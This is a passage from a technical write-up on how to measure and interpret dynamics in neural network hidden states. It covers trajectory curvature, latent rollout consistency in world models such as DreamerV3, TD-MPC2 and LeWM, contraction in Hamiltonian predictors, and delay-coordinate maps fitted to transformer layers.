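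*Trajectory curvature* is the angle between one change in the hidden state, h_{t+1} − h_t, and the next, h_{t+2} − h_{t+1}. Computing it requires no fitted map. The angle is 0 degrees for a straight path and 18 degrees for a circle of 20 equal steps. For unrelated vectors, the baseline is about 120 degrees, because successive changes share the middle vector with opposite signs, which gives them an average cosine of −½. Reducing the time between frames straightens a smooth path but doesn't change the angle for unrelated vectors. This makes the two easy to separate in video, but text has no adjustable frame rate.

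Two networks can also produce the same set of vectors in a different order or at different speeds. *Dynamical similarity analysis* compares their movement. It fits a linear map to each network, usually after joining several successive vectors, and then looks for the rotation C that makes the maps most alike:

distance = min_C ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖.

If one network goes round a circle in 20 steps and another goes round the same circle in 10, comparing only the points shows no difference. Their maps, however, rotate by 18 and 36 degrees per step, and the distance between the maps is about 0.44. If C can be a reflection, clockwise and anticlockwise rotation at the same speed have a distance of zero, so C should be limited to true rotations when the direction of motion matters.

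When language models are compared on the same text, some of the measured similarity comes from the text. Comparing each model with itself on different texts would show how much the input affects the result.

### Latent rollout consistency

A world model contains its own transition map, so researchers can test that map directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Let r(s) be the model's vector for the true state s, f the true transition and f̂ the learned one.

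1. Encoding and prediction agree: f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
2. Different states have different vectors.

To test the first condition, they encode the start of an episode, run the learned transition H times with the recorded actions, and compare the result ẑ_H with z_H, the encoding of what actually happened. *Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) is the R² of this prediction across episodes:

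LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²,

where z̄_H is the average encoding at that step.

A small error in the transition can greatly reduce the LRC over many steps. Suppose the true system multiplies a quantity by 0.99 per step and the model multiplies it by 0.9. The LRC is 0.99 after one step. After 30 steps, the true value is 74% of the original and the predicted value is 4%, so the LRC is 0.11. A probe on the encodings of real observations would score R² = 1 throughout, because it never uses the transition.

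Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed failures of this kind with a simulated cart and pole. A planner chose actions using the true equations rather than a learned world model, and the researchers added noise in different places.

| Fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transitions, with the true state as the vector | R² = 1 | R² = 1 | Both fall |
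| Noisy transitions, with the state in scrambled coordinates | Poor even without noise | R² = 1 | Both fall |
| Exact transitions, with a noisy encoder | Stays high | Stays high | LRC collapses, while reward can stay high |

The scores in the first row are perfect by definition, since the vector *is* the state. The example still shows that even a perfect probe doesn't establish correct dynamics. The last row shows that LRC can mislead, because the planner re-encodes the scene as it goes and can tolerate small errors that would grow over a long uncorrected rollout.

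Their trained models come close to the constructed case. The table gives LRC after ten steps on the cart-and-pole task.

| Input to the world model | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Images, standard context | 63.8% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| Images, standard context, plus true velocity | 37.9% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| Images, one frame of context | Not tested | 27.7% | 79.4% |
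| Images, one frame of context, plus true velocity | Not tested | 79.5% | 99.3% |

With standard image input, velocity probes had similar errors on TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but the two models' rollouts differed greatly. TD-MPC2 could still solve the task, perhaps because its policy doesn't depend on long accurate rollouts. LeWM earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Ten accurate steps aren't enough to plan a swing-up, which takes much longer.

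Adding velocity helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write that it had no effect on DreamerV3, although the ten-step score fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. They suggest a possible mismatch between the part of DreamerV3 that interprets observations, which received the velocity, and the part that predicts without observations, which did not.

The choice of coordinates can make dynamics harder to learn even when no information is missing. In another test, the researchers passed the full cart-and-pole state through up to three reversible nonlinear layers before training LeWM. LRC and reward both declined with each added layer, and LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer.

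### Why a collapsed model can score well

An encoder that gives every observation the same vector makes prediction trivial, but its LRC is undefined because the vectors have no variance. An encoder that collapses only partially can have a perfect LRC. For example, in a set of pendulum videos, the rod's length might differ between episodes but stay constant within each one. An encoder that keeps only the length produces vectors that vary across episodes. A transition that copies the vector then has an LRC of 100% at every horizon, even though the vector contains no information about the angle or the velocity.

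The one-frame LeWM may be a milder example. Its LRC was 79.4%, although probes found no usable velocity information in it. The cart and pole don't move far in ten steps, which last a fraction of a second, so a model can predict much of a position code without the velocity.

LRC adds up errors over all entries, so it also depends on the scale of each entry. Suppose one entry encodes rod length with variance 9 and another encodes the angle with variance 1. If the model predicts the length perfectly and the angle no better than guessing its mean, the LRC is 0.9. Shrinking the angle entry raises the score further without improving the predictions. This makes comparisons between models uncertain, since each model has its own coordinates.

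Probes detect these failures, because a probe for the angle would score zero on a vector that contains only the length. LRC and probes are therefore both needed, since a high probe score rules out a collapsed encoder and a high LRC rules out transitions that drift away from the encodings.

### Rollouts that shrink

The predictor can collapse even when the encoder is sound. If each predicted step brings different states 1% closer together, they keep 92% of their original distance after eight steps but only about 60% after fifty. Yalovetzky and colleagues trained on eight-step rollouts, where such a loss is barely visible.

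LeHami's own predictor can't shrink the space of vectors as a whole. It splits each vector into a position part q and a momentum part p and updates them in turn:

1. p ← p − (h/2) ∇V(q, u)
2. q ← q + h ∇T(p)
3. p ← p − (h/2) ∇V(q, u)

Here h is the time step, u is the action, and V and T are learned functions. Each line shifts one part by an amount that depends only on the other part and the action. This is a shear, like pushing a stack of cards sideways, so it changes the shape of a region but not its volume. Each line is also exactly invertible, so two different states never become the same.

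This guarantee covers the whole space, whereas real data occupy a thin surface within it. A predictor could squeeze that surface and stretch the space in other directions. Yalovetzky and colleagues therefore measured contraction on the data with four ratios, each comparing the predicted vectors with the encodings of the true frames at the same step:

- the distance between rollouts that began at different frames
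- the area of a small patch of the data surface
- the spread of all the vectors around their average
- the effective number of dimensions they occupy

A ratio of 1 is correct, and a lower ratio means contraction. Because the comparison is with the true motion, the converging states of a damped pendulum would not count against a model.

The table compares LeHami to a transformer predictor with the same encoder and input. The untrained column comes from one random set of weights.

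| Environment and steps | Distance, transformer | Distance, LeHami | Area, transformer | Area, LeHami | Area, untrained LeHami |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free pendulum, 30 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| Motor-driven pendulum, 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 5.09 |
| Mass on a spring, 50 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Two orbiting bodies, 70 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
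| Cart and pole, 70 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The transformer and a multilayer perceptron contracted in every environment. The contraction per step was tiny. For the mass on a spring, a ratio of 0.83 after 50 steps corresponds to about 0.4% per step. The untrained results confirm that preserving volume in the whole space does not guarantee preserving it on the data surface. On the cart and pole, even the trained LeHami contracted that surface, probably because its definition of momentum assumes a mass that doesn't depend on the pole's angle.

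Avoiding contraction helped on the free pendulum. After 30 steps, LeHami's average angle error was 0.46 radians, compared with 1.07 for the transformer and 1.20 for always guessing the mean. But for the orbiting bodies, LeHami's position error was 0.42 and the transformer's was 0.18, even though the transformer's rollouts had moved closer together and LeHami's had drifted apart. The standard LeWM with three-frame encodings was more accurate than LeHami in four of the five environments. On the free pendulum, its predictions kept the true spread but no longer matched the true state, a failure that none of the four ratios is designed to detect.

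Contraction isn't always a defect of the architecture, either. If the encoding lacks velocity, merging the rollouts gives the smallest squared error.

### What a fitted map means in a transformer

A map fitted to a recurrent network approximates the network's update rule, so the map's eigenvalues describe how the network updates its state. The same is true of LeWM's predictor if we define its state as all the encodings it receives.

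In a transformer, each new hidden state depends on the whole key-value cache. Let h_t^ℓ be the vector at position t after layer ℓ. To compute h_{t+1}^ℓ, layer ℓ uses keys and values from the previous layer's vectors, h_1^{ℓ−1} to h_{t+1}^{ℓ−1}, but never uses h_t^ℓ. Therefore, if we keep the text fixed and change h_t^ℓ, h_{t+1}^ℓ stays exactly the same. When the model generates its own text, the change can affect h_{t+1}^ℓ only by altering which token comes next.

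A linear map that predicts each position's hidden state from the previous position's state in the same layer can fit very well even if the model computes nothing like it. Neighbouring states may resemble each other only because both draw on the same earlier text. An eigenvalue of 0.99 would then reflect how slowly the topic changes, rather than a memory in that layer that decays by 1% per token.

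Researchers can test a map A by adding a small vector δ to h_t and checking whether the later vector changes by Aδ. A map between positions within one transformer layer always fails this test, since vectors in the same layer don't affect each other. A map from h_t^ℓ to h_{t+1}^{ℓ+1} could pass, because the next layer's attention connects those two vectors, but it would account for only one of the many earlier positions that affect the result.

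*Delay coordinates* offer a partial remedy. Instead of h_t alone, the map receives several successive vectors, h_t, h_{t−1}, …, h_{t−k+1}. Suppose a pendulum swings gently with a period of 20 steps and each vector contains only its position q_t. The best linear prediction from one position is q_{t+1} ≈ cos(18°) q_t ≈ 0.951 q_t. This eigenvalue suggests that the swing halves in about 14 steps, when in fact it never decays. With two positions, the prediction is exact:

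q_{t+1} = 2 cos(18°) q_t − q_{t−1}.

Its eigenvalues are those of a rotation by 18 degrees per step, with no decay. The second position provided the missing velocity. A theorem by Floris Takens generalises this to deterministic systems. If a system's long-run behaviour has d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive values of almost any single measurement are enough to determine its state.

The theorem assumes noiseless measurements and no outside input. With noise, nearby positions give a poor estimate of velocity, as they do for window probes. Text also adds a new token at every step, and earlier vectors can't determine a token that someone else chooses. The map can take that token as an input, but it still lacks any information the window leaves out. In the example with fifty stored digits, the pairs lie several hundred tokens before the query. A window of 300 vectors with 4,096 numbers each would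 give the map more than 1.2 million inputs and might still not reach the right digit.

Predicting a hidden state from a longer window of earlier states does not show how the model computes it. In a transformer, changing h_{t−1}^ℓ or any earlier vector in layer ℓ leaves h_{t+1}^ℓ unchanged, as long as the text stays the same. Delay coordinates can make the prediction accurate, but only an intervention can show which vectors the model used.
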